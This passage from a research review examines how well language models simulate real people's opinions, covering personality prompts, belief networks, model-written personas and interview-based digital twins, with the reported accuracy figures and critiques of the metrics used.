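*Evaluating the Simulation of Human Personality-Driven Susceptibility to Misinformation with LLMs* (Pratelli and Petrocchi, 2025) examined beliefs about the news rather than decisions. It used an earlier experiment by Calvillo and colleagues, in which Americans took a 30-item Big Five test and rated the accuracy of 24 political headlines from early 2020. Half the headlines were true, and equal numbers favoured liberals and conservatives. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were given the personality test answers of 336 of these people and responded as them.

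The main measure was news discernment:

discernment = average accuracy rating of true headlines − average accuracy rating of false headlines

Ratings run from 1 to 4. Someone who gives true headlines an average of 3.1 and false ones 1.8 has a discernment of 1.3, and someone who believes everything equally has a discernment of 0.

People who were more agreeable, conscientious or open showed higher discernment, while extraverts showed lower discernment. GPT-4o reproduced the three positive links but not the negative one for extraversion, and it also differed from people on neuroticism. On false headlines alone, agreeable and conscientious agents were less easily fooled, as in the human data, but the link with openness changed with the model's settings.

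The model got three of the five links in the right direction, which is some evidence that it has learned how personality relates to judgment. Pratelli and Petrocchi's results don't rule out a simpler explanation, that the model associates pleasant, responsible and curious people with good judgment. Such a model would get exactly those three links right and get extraversion wrong, because extraversion is also a likeable trait but goes with worse discernment.

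The human pattern isn't firmly established either, so a model can match one sample and contradict another. Of the other studies that Pratelli and Petrocchi review, a German one with 530 people found only the link with extraversion. One in Singapore found that people high in openness were *more* likely to believe false headlines, and a small British one found no significant links.

Pratelli and Petrocchi also report that adding a personality changed the ratings significantly for most headlines. That comparison is weak because the model gave only one rating per headline without a personality, and the researchers added random noise to turn it into a spread of ratings. The significance of the differences therefore depends partly on how much noise they chose to add.

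### Attitudes crowd out everything else

*Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (Choi, Young and Ferrara, 2026) studied belief in false claims using richer profiles, which contained attitudes instead of Big Five traits. The profiles came from surveys of 486 Americans about public health, 377 Americans about climate change and 708 South Koreans about pandemic politics. They included demographics, attitudes and habits such as political leaning and trust in science, and facts about the people each respondent discussed things with. The models rated the accuracy of false claims, such as the claim that vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals, and how willing they would be to share them.

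The simulated answers correlated modestly with the real ones. To see what drove the answers, Choi and colleagues fitted a regression that shrinks the weight of unhelpful predictors. The whole profile explained between 4% and 23% of the variation in belief and sharing in the human data, and substantially more in the simulated data. The models relied too heavily on attitudes and habits and largely ignored a person's social circle, which mattered for real people.

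The models also overstated how closely sharing is tied to belief. Among people, the correlation between the two was 0.61 for health claims, 0.42 for climate claims and 0.34 for political claims. Choi and colleagues cite earlier research in which people shared 16% of headlines despite judging them inaccurate, and other studies in which people shared for reasons such as entertainment or showing which side they were on. If simulated people share only what they believe, a simulated network will misrepresent why false claims spread and overstate how much correcting beliefs would help.

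### What models report and what they do

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared how models described themselves in questionnaires with how they behaved in tasks adapted from psychology. In the risk-taking task, the model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, after being told that good cards win points and bad ones lose them. In the sycophancy task, it answered a moral dilemma with no correct solution, then answered again after seeing a user's opposing opinion. It was scored on whether it switched to the user's side.

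The researchers first tested 12 models without assigning them a trait. Only about 24% of the links between self-reported traits and behaviour were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the same direction as in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The largest Qwen model did better, with 82% of all its links matching the human direction. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 68% and 64%, which chance could still explain.

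Then they gave the models an agreeable persona and measured how well each score predicted whether a model had been given it. An increase of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the persona was present by about 50. The same increase in sycophancy multiplied them by 1.03, almost no change. Across three ways of writing the persona, the largest factor for sycophancy was about 1.4. A persona with strong self-control changed the questionnaire answers in the same way but had no significant effect on the card game.

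This seems to contradict Huang and colleagues, whose agents responded to personality too strongly. The most likely reason is that the tasks differ in how closely they resemble the description of the trait. A scenario about base jumping involves thrills and danger, so a prompt about an energetic, assertive person suggests an obvious answer, while a card game with points contains no such hint. Closeness in meaning also mattered in the European personas of Suchecki and Florès.

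If that explanation is right, the effect of a Big Five prompt on an opinion depends on how the question is worded. An agent prompted to be agreeable will probably say yes when asked whether society should be kinder to the unemployed. If the question describes the same policy in terms of tax thresholds, the agent may answer as it would without the prompt. In real people, the effect of traits on opinions depends less on such cues. Researchers could check whether wording matters this much for agents by asking them about one policy in both ways.

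A separate dispute is whether personality tests apply to language models at all. *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) examines whether tests developed for humans appropriately describe models or the differences between them. A model can simulate people without having a personality of its own, as long as it predicts their answers.

### Inferring a state of mind before answering

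Some researchers think the fault is in going straight from a profile to an answer. *Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that splits the process into three steps. The method draws on the psychologists Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda's theory that stable dispositions affect behaviour through the thoughts and feelings that a particular situation sets off.

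The model first receives the profile without the question and scores the person from 0 to 1 on five dispositions (not the Big Five), such as sensitivity to fairness and dislike of uncertainty. It also writes rules, for instance that a risk of betrayal makes this person less cooperative. It then receives the situation and the dispositions, but not the profile, and estimates the person's current state, including trust, inner conflict and fear of exploitation. Finally, it chooses an answer from that state alone.

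Deng and colleagues tested this on two well-known sets of experiments from the early 1990s, one on decisions under uncertainty and one on what students think their peers believe about drinking. They scored each group result by its distance from the human one:

score = 1 − |simulated result − real result| / largest possible difference

If 50% of people cooperate in a game and 30% of the agents do, the score is 0.8. The method's average score ranged from 0.82 to 0.88 across four models, while the best competing prompt for each model scored between 0.75 and 0.82. Leaving out the estimate of the person's state lowered the average by 0.04 to 0.06.

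The improvement was consistent, but the scoring is generous, since even prompts with no information about the participants scored about 0.7. The score also compares only groups, so it can't show whether the method predicts each person's answers correctly. The extra steps can't add facts about a person that the profile lacks. They may help a model use a personality description more sensibly, but Deng and colleagues did not test this on political or social opinions.

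### The comparison that is still missing

Few studies have compared the opinions that Big Five prompts produce on specific issues with those of matched people. Pratelli and Petrocchi come close, but they used headlines, which are either true or false, so a model can draw on what it knows about the facts. Huang and colleagues asked about personal decisions rather than opinions on issues. Pohl and colleagues and Proma and colleagues compared their personas' initial opinions with those of real people, but the personas combined personality with demographics. Pohl and colleagues removed the personality scores only from prompts that already gave the person's true stance.

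Researchers could test this directly by asking each model for opinions on many issues three times: with the person's own Big Five scores, with a stranger's, and with none. They could also compare the trait coefficients in the human and simulated answers to see whether the model had exaggerated the link between personality and opinion.

Such a test needs many participants because the links between people's traits and opinions are weak. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1, researchers need about 780 people, twice as many as Pohl and colleagues had. With fewer, they may not be able to tell whether a model has exaggerated a small effect or invented one.

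## Adding a person's related answers, or invented details

Age, schooling and personality leave most of the variation in people's attitudes unexplained, so simulated opinions can't become much more realistic unless the prompt contains something else about the person. Including the person's true initial stance would be enough, as it largely was for Pohl and colleagues, but anyone who knows that stance doesn't need a model to guess it. Researchers have tried two substitutes: the person's real answers to other questions, and a life story that a language model makes up. Real answers improve predictions when they concern a related subject. An invented story can make a simulated character more consistent, but it doesn't make the character more like any particular person, and it can shift the opinions of a whole simulated population in one direction.

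### A single related opinion

People who believe that the living can talk with the dead are also more likely to believe in ghosts and astrology. In *Beyond Demographics*, Chuang, Nirunwiroj and colleagues (2024) call a set of such links a belief network, and they used one to choose which of a person's opinions to put in the prompt. Some of these researchers also worked on the study that simulated ten global-warming deniers.

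Their data came from 564 Americans who rated 64 factual statements in 2018, from −3 (certainly false) to 3 (certainly true), with no neutral option. Vincent Frigo, one of the team, had earlier calculated the correlation between every pair of statements, then looked for a few underlying scales, called factors, that could account for most of those correlations. Nine factors accounted for 72% of the variance. His method kept the factors uncorrelated and, as far as possible, tied each statement to only one of them.

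A statement's loading is its correlation with a factor. If the factors are uncorrelated, the loadings give the approximate correlation between any two statements:

correlation between A and B ≈ sum over all factors of (loading of A × loading of B)

Suppose a statement about talking with the dead loads 0.8 on one factor, a statement about souls leaving the body loads 0.7 on the same factor, and both load near 0 on the other eight. Their correlation is then about 0.56, so either answer explains about 31% of the variance in the other. Openness explains about a tenth as much of the variance in people's overall political orientation. Statements tied to different factors have a correlation near 0, so knowing one answer hardly helps to predict the other.

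The factors divided the 64 statements into nine clusters, including 12 statements about the supernatural and six about partisan disputes such as gun control. The statement with the highest loading in each cluster supplied the opinion for the prompt, and the models predicted the person's ratings of the other 55. An early workshop version of *Beyond Demographics* covered only 18 topics and two factors.

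The table gives the mean absolute error for each kind of prompt. The demographic facts included age, gender, race, education, income, home state and political leaning.

| Information in the prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o mini | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.68 | 1.46 | 1.43 | 2.05 |
| Demographics | 1.70 | 1.33 | 1.51 | 1.91 |
| One related opinion | 1.48 | 1.19 | 1.33 | 1.90 |
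| Demographics and one unrelated opinion | 1.67 | 1.35 | 1.55 | 2.16 |
| Demographics and one related opinion | 1.34 | 1.16 | 1.29 | 1.60 |
| Demographics, related opinion and the answer itself | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.68 | 1.06 |

Demographics alone made little consistent difference. Adding a related opinion reduced the error for all four models, while an unrelated opinion left it about the same or increased it. All four models are old and far weaker than current ones. Llama 3.1 8B was off by more than a point on average even when the prompt contained the answer, so some of its errors come from failing to use information in the prompt.

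An invented example shows how a related opinion can help. A man thinks that some people can probably talk with the dead and that people can probably project their souls out of their bodies. The survey words both statements negatively ("No one is able to converse with the dead"), so he rates both −2. Given only his demographics, a model might follow the scientific consensus and predict a 3 for the statement about souls, an error of five points. If the prompt also includes his rating of the statement about the dead, the model might predict −1, an error of one point. His opinion of gun laws would help little, because it belongs to another cluster.

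The real gains varied just as much between subjects. Chuang and colleagues measured how far the related opinion moved a model from its error with demographics alone towards its error when it had the answer:

relative gain = (error with demographics − error with related opinion added) / (error with demographics − error with answer given)

For GPT-3.5 and the supernatural cluster, this gain is (2.58 − 1.26) / (2.58 − 0.41), or 61%. For the partisan cluster it was only 6%. Even without any demographics in the prompt, the related opinion only reduced the partisan error from 1.43 to 1.36, so the gain wasn't small mainly because the prompt already contained the person's political leaning. Gains averaged over the nine clusters ranged from 14% for GPT-4o mini to 40% for Llama. Llama's figure is high partly because it made such large errors when the prompt included the answer itself, which shrinks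 the denominator.

A model could also reduce its error by repeating the rating in the prompt regardless of its meaning. To check this, the researchers added a reversed version of each seeded statement, so that the prompt contained both "certainly true" and "certainly false". GPT-3.5's average error rose only from 1.34 to 1.41, so it wasn't just copying the words. But the researchers had no baseline that assigns the person's seeded rating to every other statement in the cluster, so it is unclear how much the models added beyond that.

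The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 (trained it further) on the respondents' demographics and their ratings of the seeded statement, then asked it for the other ratings in the cluster. The error fell from 2.58 to 1.29 for the supernatural and from 1.41 to 1.25 for partisan disputes, much the same as with prompting.

This result raises doubt about the source of the improvement. The seeded opinions were in the training examples, but after fine-tuning the prompt contained only the person's demographics. Unless the model had memorised which opinion went with each profile, it could not identify the individuals who believe in talking with the dead. It may just have learned that the respondents were more willing to believe in the supernatural than it had predicted, and part of the gain from prompting could have the same cause. Giving each agent a stranger's opinion on the seeded statement, as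 Wang, Shan and Ku did with whole profiles, would test whether that gain depends on having the person's own opinion.

### Opinions on whatever came up

Most data about real people don't include a related answer for every question. In *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs*, Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues (2025) used data from 5,775 members of Debate.org, a website where people debated a wide range of topics. They gave nine downloadable models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the oldest 80% of each member's stances, about 16 on average. The models then predicted whether the member agreed with the propositions in the other 20%. The researchers removed earlier stances nearly identical to the one being predicted.

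The score averages how well a model identifies agreement and how well it identifies disagreement, and random guessing would get about 50%. The models averaged 50.5% with no information, 56.0% with demographics, 56.5% with earlier stances and 57.8% with both. The best model, Phi-4, reached only 63.5%.

A dozen or more real opinions thus improved the predictions only a little, probably because few of them bore on the question. In one of the researchers' examples, the question is whether the universe needs a God to explain it. The user's known opinions concern undiscovered animals, a fight between superheroes and the place of faith, so only some of them are useful.

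Earlier stances helped much more than demographics did on cars and travel, where tastes vary a lot within any demographic group. On politics and religion, earlier stances added little beyond the demographics. But the demographics included political and religious ideology, so the profile already contained a closely related opinion on these subjects.

Irrelevant information in a persona can make predictions worse. Do, Kawaguchi and colleagues report in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Opinions* that a single irrelevant item can skew predictions by up to 30%, and their method starts by filtering such items out. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) found a similar problem in simulated experiments, where a model can infer different people from the same short persona when the treatments differ. For example, it might assume that a customer offered an expensive product is rich. Adding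 attributes relevant to the treatment and the outcome reduced the resulting bias, but less relevant attributes helped inconsistently and sometimes increased it.

### Seven facts or about 175 answers

A long survey is likely to contain something relevant to most questions. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026) simulated French, German and Spanish participants in the Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe, which interviews people aged 50 and over. They built two agents for each person. The first was given seven facts: country, age, gender, employment, financial situation, education and marital status. The second was also given the person's other survey answers, about 175 on average. These were answers to fixed questions, whereas some researchers build agents from interview transcripts.

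Both agents ran on Qwen3 14B, a fairly small model, because the survey's privacy rules prevented the researchers from sending the data to an outside company. They compared the answer distributions on 15 questions using the total variation distance:

distance = ½ × sum over all options of |simulated share − real share|

On average, 42% of the demographic agents' simulated answers would have to change to match the real distribution, compared with 28% for the answer-based agents. The answer-based agents were closer to the real distribution on 12 of the 15 questions.

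Some of the largest improvements were on health questions. For people's ratings of their own health, the distance fell from 51% to 13%. The researchers had removed only the question being predicted, so the prompt still contained many other answers about the person's health. This makes the task easier than predicting an opinion on a new subject, but the result fits the evidence that related answers are the useful ones. The extra answers made the distribution slightly worse for two questions, about recent sadness and changes in memory.

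Predictions about individuals improved too. When people estimated their chances of working full-time after 63, the correlation between their answers and the agents' was 0.08 for the demographic agents and 0.28 for the answer-based ones. A random forest (a standard statistical method) trained on other people's real answers to the same question reached 0.44. However, it matched the distribution of people's answers much less closely, with a distance of 60% compared with 33% for the answer-based agents, probably because it produces best guesses and so avoids extremes.

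The same question shows how demographic agents' estimates bunch around the average. Many real people were nearly certain that they would still be working, or nearly certain that they would not. The demographic agents put most of their estimates in between, and their distance from the real distribution was 49%. The answer-based agents split into two groups, as real people did, but gave too few extreme answers.

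### Too many correct answers

Both kinds of agent also showed more financial knowledge than the real respondents. One question asked how much €2,000 would grow to in two years at 10% interest. The correct answer is 2,000 × 1.1² = €2,420, and a common mistake is to add €200 twice and get €2,400. Nearly all the demographic agents chose the correct answer. The distance between their answers and the real distribution was 58%, which implies that only about 42% of the real respondents got it right.

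The answer-based agents made more mistakes, including the common one, and their distance fell to 37%. They were still too accurate and failed to reproduce people's "don't know" answers. Their prompts could include the person's mistakes on other sums, such as the price of a sofa in a half-price sale, so a lack of relevant information is not the whole problem. The models may have prioritized the correct answer over the persona, as Proma and colleagues' reasoning models seemed to do with false statements.

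Garzón and colleagues found the same faults when they compared their agents with national results from Eurobarometer, the European Union's opinion survey. That comparison is rougher because Eurobarometer interviews adults of all ages, while the agents represented people over 50.

### A regression with interactions

The researchers then tried to reproduce an American study by Jacobs-Lawson and Hershey of 270 working adults. That study predicted how much people save for retirement from their financial knowledge, their focus on the future and their tolerance of risk. Its main finding was a three-way interaction, meaning that the effect of each factor depended on the combination of the other two. With K for knowledge, F for future focus and R for risk tolerance, the regression was:

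saving = b₁K + b₂F + b₃R + b₄KF + b₅KR + b₆FR + b₇KFR

If b₄ to b₇ are all zero, a given increase in knowledge goes with the same increase in saving for everyone. If any of them is not zero, the same increase in knowledge might go with much more saving for a cautious planner and hardly any more for someone who lives from day to day.

For this test, the agents represented General Social Survey respondents. The demographic agents again had seven facts, and the answer-based agents had about 465 answers. The table shows the standardised coefficients, with asterisks marking the statistically significant ones.

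| Term | Real people | Seven demographics | Survey answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 0.51* | 0.60* | 0.83* |
| Future focus | 0.25* | 0.19* | 0.09* |
| Risk tolerance | 0.16* | 0.16* | 0.05 |
| Knowledge × future | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.09* |
| Knowledge × risk | −0.07 | 0.04 | −0.02 |
| Risk × future | 0.13* | −0.02 | −0.09* |
| Knowledge × future × risk | −0.19* | −0.05 | −0.09* |
| R² | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

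Only the answer-based agents produced significant interactions, which Garzón and colleagues count in their favour. But people showed two interactions, and these agents reproduced one at half its size and reversed the other. They also produced a third that people did not show. The demographic agents were closer to the human figures on all three main effects.

The difference on the three-way interaction is also weak evidence. One coefficient is significant and the other is not, but they are only 0.04 apart. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the standard error of that difference is about 0.06, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The regression therefore adds little to the case for survey answers, which rests on the 15 European questions.

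The other three scores predicted saving better in both kinds of agent than in people, with an R² well above the human 0.59. This resembles the excessive constraint that Barrie and Cerina found in political opinions.

The American agents give clearer evidence on bunching. The ten most common sets of answers to the six questions about future focus accounted for 31.8% of the demographic agents and 8.9% of the answer-based ones. When the researchers cut the persona to age, gender and country, the ten most common sets accounted for 88.4% of agents. The researchers did not have the original participants' individual answers, so they could not check which level of variety was realistic.

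Four of the six researchers work for the insurer AXA, and a fifth, Michael Bernstein, co-founded Simile AI, which develops simulations of this kind. A result favouring richer agents may benefit that company, although the paper reports failures in both kinds of agent and advises policymakers to be very cautious with either.

### Personas that a model writes itself

Few researchers have 175 answers from each person they want to simulate, and it is tempting to have a language model fill in the rest. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, tested this practice with about a million personas and six downloadable models. They compared four levels of detail:

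- age, sex, race and state, sampled from census data without a language model
- the same facts plus income, education, occupation and similar items, which a model chose from fixed lists
- further items such as Big Five scores, habits, ideology and party, also chosen by a model
- a free description that a model wrote from the census facts.

The researchers then simulated presidential elections with 1,000 personas per state. The plain census personas came closest to the real results. As the share of invented content grew, the simulated voters moved left. When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the free descriptions and cast the votes for 2024, the Democrats won every state. Simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections showed a similar drift, even though the models had probably seen the results in their training text.

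The drift extended beyond politics. Personas with more invented detail more often preferred an expensive green car to a cheap polluting one, a humanities degree to a science degree, and *La La Land* to *Transformers*. Li and colleagues had no answers from real people to these questions, so they could show only that the detail changed the personas' answers. To test realism, they also used 500 questions from Pew surveys, and how closely the answers matched those of the American public again depended on the type of persona.

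A likely explanation is the tone of the invented text, which became more positive as the models wrote more of it. The free descriptions often used words such as "love", "proud" and "community" and rarely mentioned hardship. Li and colleagues suggest that these warm, emotional characters skew answers on social questions. However, Yi-34B, which they tested separately, leaned strongly to the right rather than the left when simulating the 2020 election.

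When a model fills in someone's party, it also decides how many supporters each party has. Suppose a state is evenly split between Democrats and Republicans, but the model makes 70% of the personas Democrats. It then has every Democrat and one in ten Republicans vote Democratic:

Democratic share = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 73%

Most of the 23-point error arises before the personas vote. With real party figures, the same voting behaviour would give 55%. Better voting instructions can't correct this earlier error, and a researcher who checks only whether each persona votes in character won't notice it.

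Persona text also affects group-level results. In Wang, Shan and Ku's study, synthetic personas gave worse population estimates than no profile did. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) found that, in simulated social networks, the main cause of polarised outcomes was the instructions inside the personas, not just their demographic labels. A researcher could easily mistake this polarisation for an effect of the network.

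### The case for more detailed profiles

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. Their subtitle calls a more detailed and realistic persona profile "all you need". They gave a 120-item Big Five test to sets of 600 personas, all simulated by DeepSeek-V3, and compared how average scores changed with age in the simulation and in real people. For each trait they measured the distance between the two age curves, then combined the five distances:

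total distance = √(d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + d₄² + d₅²)

| Personas | Total distance from human curves |
|---|---|
| Model-written from census facts | 70.25 |
| The same, with an instruction not to seem perfect or overly positive | 63.45 |
| Model-written in the style of a novel, at least 2,000 words each | 51.21 |
| Fictional characters created by human authors | 23.75 |

This is a real improvement, but it is weak evidence for a general rule about detail. The second step only changed the instructions for answering the test and added no detail. The last and largest step changed who wrote the personas. Extraversion moved further from the human curve over the first three rows, from 21.05 to 30.80, while the other traits improved overall. The experiment used only one model.

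Bai and colleagues also tested whether detail made individual characters more stable. They took five model-written personas, reduced each to a line or so, and ran 300 personality tests on both versions. The detailed versions gave more consistent scores. Two of the short versions described women of 21 and 23 with almost no other information. A sorting program could hardly tell their test results apart, scoring 0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the full descriptions, it scored 0.92.

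These results don't contradict those of Li and colleagues, because the two teams measured different things. Bai and colleagues did not ask about opinions or compare any persona with a real individual. Personality explains little of people's politics, so a simulated population can have a realistic level of anxiety at every age and still choose a different candidate than real voters do.

Both studies found the same underlying fault, which is that models write overly positive personas. The ordinary model-written personas in Bai and colleagues' experiment were too agreeable, too conscientious and too free of worry, and Li and colleagues found similarly cheerful descriptions. The bias was smaller when the prompt asked for fears and conflicts in novel-like detail, and smaller still when people had written the characters. In an appendix, Bai and colleagues warn of a "double bias" in synthetic profiles,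 where a model's preferences affect first the persona and then its answers.

### Why an invented story can't identify a real opinion

The two young women were easy to tell apart because the model had invented different lives for them. If the women were real, those invented details would not show which of them supports a basic income. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) gives a simpler example from a nutrition survey, in which two 67-year-old white women have the same profile but one eats 800 calories and the other 2,200. A model could invent a large appetite for one of them, but it would choose the wrong woman about half the time.

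A simple equation expresses the point. If a model writes a story using only a person's demographics, then:

P(real opinion | demographics and story) = P(real opinion | demographics)

The left side is the probability that the person holds an opinion given the demographics and the story, and the right side is the same probability given only the demographics. They are equal because the real person had no influence on the story except through the demographics. Adding a story, however long, therefore can't improve the best possible prediction. A real answer to a related question may improve it, because the answer came from the person and the same causes may have shaped both opinions.

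A real model is not the best possible predictor, so an invented biography might still help it make better use of the demographics. It might just as easily introduce the model's own preferences, and a reader cannot tell from the biography which has happened. *Position*, a paper on synthetic personas, warns against treating vivid narratives as evidence of realism and recommends that researchers state where the information in a persona came from.

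Invented variation is useful when the goal is a realistic population and researchers fit the variation to real data. Bang and colleagues gave each persona stable departures from its party's usual position on particular issues, so that one simulated Republican might consistently favour climate regulation. They then adjusted the answers to match the real totals for the population and for each party, without using any individual's survey answers. In every combination of two model families and three surveys, this produced more realistic correlations between issues than six other types of persona did at the same level of consistency. Researchers could use such personas to start a debate simulation with a plausible mix of views, including people who disagree with their own party. They would still need real answers to work out a particular person's views.

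## Digital twins built from interviews and long surveys

A digital twin is a simulated respondent built from one real person's interview or many survey answers, and meant to answer new questions as that person would. A few demographic facts reveal little about someone's attitudes, so researchers hope that two hours of conversation or 500 survey answers will reveal enough. The results are mixed. Twins clearly did better than demographic personas on a general social survey, where their interviews or survey answers had often touched on the subject of the question. On new subjects, twins with over 500 answers were hardly more accurate than personas with 14 demographic facts.

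### Two-hour interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built digital twins of 1,052 Americans in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. An AI interviewer spoke with each person for about two hours, following a script that sociologists had written for an earlier project. It asked for the person's life story and their views on subjects such as race and policing, and improvised follow-up questions. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. Each time the researchers asked a twin a question, they put the person's whole transcript in the prompt and told GPT-4o to imitate that person.

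The participants also answered 177 General Social Survey questions twice, two weeks apart. The twins gave a person's exact answer 68.9% of the time, while people repeated their own answers 81.3% of the time. The study's best-known result, a relative accuracy of 85%, is the first figure divided by the second.

Twins given only four facts about each participant (age, gender, race and political ideology) had a relative accuracy of 71%. Twins given a short paragraph that participants had written about themselves did no better, at 70%.

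### What relative accuracy means

Relative accuracy allows for people's inconsistency:

relative accuracy = twin's accuracy / person's accuracy in repeating their own answers

This is reasonable, because we can't expect a simulation to match answers that people themselves would change. But a second large project shows that the ratio can make a weak result look strong.

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, had 2,058 Americans answer 500 questions in three rounds. A fourth round repeated 88 of the questions, about two weeks later for those from the third round and about four weeks later for those from the first. Most of the repeated questions came from experiments on reasoning and from a study of shopping decisions, so this was mainly a test of behaviour rather than opinion. The score gave partial credit for near misses:

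accuracy = 1 − |twin's answer − real answer| / range of the scale

The twins scored 71.7% and people's own repeated answers scored 81.7%, so the twins' relative accuracy was about 88%. But random guessing scored 59.2%, a relative accuracy of 72%. The twins therefore closed (71.7 − 59.2) / (81.7 − 59.2), or 56%, of the gap between random guessing and people's repeated answers.

Relative accuracy can exceed 100%. Suppose a man answers "agree" 80% of the time and "disagree" the rest, depending on his mood. His answers on two occasions will match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A twin that always answers "agree" will match him 80% of the time, for a relative accuracy of 80/68, or 118%. A relative accuracy of 85% therefore doesn't mean that a twin has captured 85% of what is predictable about a person.

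### The same interviews with a newer model

Park and colleagues released a revised version in November 2026, titled *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. It replaces GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5 and adds twins built from the person's other survey answers, either alone or combined with the interview. The last column of the table shows how far each method moved from the demographic personas towards people's own consistency.

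| Information in the prompt | Exact answers | Relative accuracy | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 0% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 47% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 65% |
| (People's own answers two weeks later) | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

A twin could do well simply because the interviewer had asked nearly the same question. To prevent this, the researchers compared every interview question with every survey question and removed 27 survey questions that overlapped. The interviews still contained the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions and clues to about another four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. For the other half, the interviews apparently contained nothing useful.

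Much of the interview was also unnecessary. After the researchers randomly removed 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

The 2024 version concluded that interviews were more effective than surveys. In the 2026 version, twins built from survey answers did as well as twins built from interviews, and better on attitudes. Both the model and the information available to the survey twins had changed. In 2024, the researchers removed all answers in the same category as the question being predicted. In 2026, they removed only the answers to the questions being predicted, so a twin could see the person's views on closely related matters. This fits the earlier evidence from belief networks that related answers are the useful ones.

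More information also made the simulated population more realistic, though it remained distorted.

| Measure | Demographics | Interview and survey answers | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers, relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average correlation between two questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Average correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Typical size of experimental effects, relative to people's | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |

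Correlations between the twins' opinions were still almost twice as strong as in real people. The last row covers five psychology experiments, which are too few to generalise from, but an effect five times too large is a reason for caution about using twins to measure persuasion.

The original version of the 2024 study reported that interviews reduced the differences in accuracy between racial and ideological groups. This result only partly held with Opus 5.5. Interviews alone did not significantly reduce the gap between ideological groups, and the gap between racial groups was 1.8 percentage points larger than with demographics. Combining interviews with survey answers narrowed the ideological gap from 7.9 points to 5.2, the same size as the gap in people's own consistency.

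In both versions, interviews did not improve predictions of how people would behave in economic games, such as how much money they would share. Predicting the average choice for everyone was about as accurate as using any of the prompts.

Three of the researchers co-founded the company Simile, and a fourth owns shares in it. They designed the study and collected the data before the company existed, but revised the paper afterwards.

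### New questions for the same people

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) is the strictest test of twins. The researchers invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 people took part in at least one. The studies measured 164 outcomes, including attitudes to hiring by algorithm, willingness to share misinformation and interest in particular jobs. Each twin was GPT-4.1 given one person's answers to over 500 earlier questions. The researchers compared twins with people using the same partial-credit score as Toubia and colleagues, and the correlation between the two on each outcome.

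| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| (Random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The difference in accuracy between the last two rows is not statistically significant. The 14 facts included party and ideology. The twins' correlation was higher, but at 0.20 it accounts for only 4% of the variance.

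Correlation can improve without accuracy improving, because correlation measures whether the twins put people in the right order. In an example from Peng and colleagues, two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic personas might give 3 for both, and full twins 3 and 5. Both methods are wrong by one point for each person, but only the twins show who feels less in control. That ordering might help a company find its most interested customers, but debate agents given the twins' ratings as their initial beliefs would still start one point too high.

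Park and colleagues reported much higher correlations in 2024. Peng and colleagues point out that Park and colleagues calculated them across the questions each person answered, rather than across people for each question. As in Proma and colleagues' study, such a correlation can be high even if the simulation doesn't distinguish between people.

Peng and colleagues identify five distortions:

- **Insufficient individuation.** The twins stayed too close to the answers the model gives without any information about a person. Their answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.
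- **Stereotyping.** The twins' answers were closer to those of demographic personas than to those of the real people.
- **Representation bias.** The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.
- **Ideological biases.** The twins were more trusting of other people than their human counterparts were, more willing to pay taxes for healthcare, and more accepting of hiring by algorithm.
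- **Hyper-rationality.** The twins knew too much and reasoned too well. On questions with correct answers, they tended to show perfect knowledge.

The twins' answers differed from those of demographic personas by an average of 13% of the scale, and from people's real answers by 25%. This is weaker evidence of stereotyping than it looks, because real answers contain variation that no record could predict, so even two sets of good guesses would be closer to each other than to the real answers. The twins and personas also came from the same model and probably share some of its errors.

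Park and colleagues ran a similar check in their 2026 version and got a different result. Twins with both interviews and survey answers agreed with the real person on 73% of questions and with a simulation that had no personal information on 64%. Demographic personas agreed with the real person less often (61%) than with that simulation (75%).

The two projects differ in several ways that could explain this. Park and colleagues' survey twins had access to answers on related subjects, while Peng and colleagues chose many subjects that the record hardly covered. The demographic personas in the first project also contained fewer facts, which made them easier to outperform. A better model might account for some of the difference, although Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and no version of their twins had a correlation above 0.23. Their questions and data are public, so running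 Opus 5.5 on them would help settle how much the model matters.

Political opinions were among the subjects with lower-than-average correlations. Toubia and colleagues had found an especially large error on deportation. About 45% of their participants supported increasing it, but 74% of the twins opposed an increase, even though each twin had been given its participant's party and ideology.

### Pew's synthetic surveys

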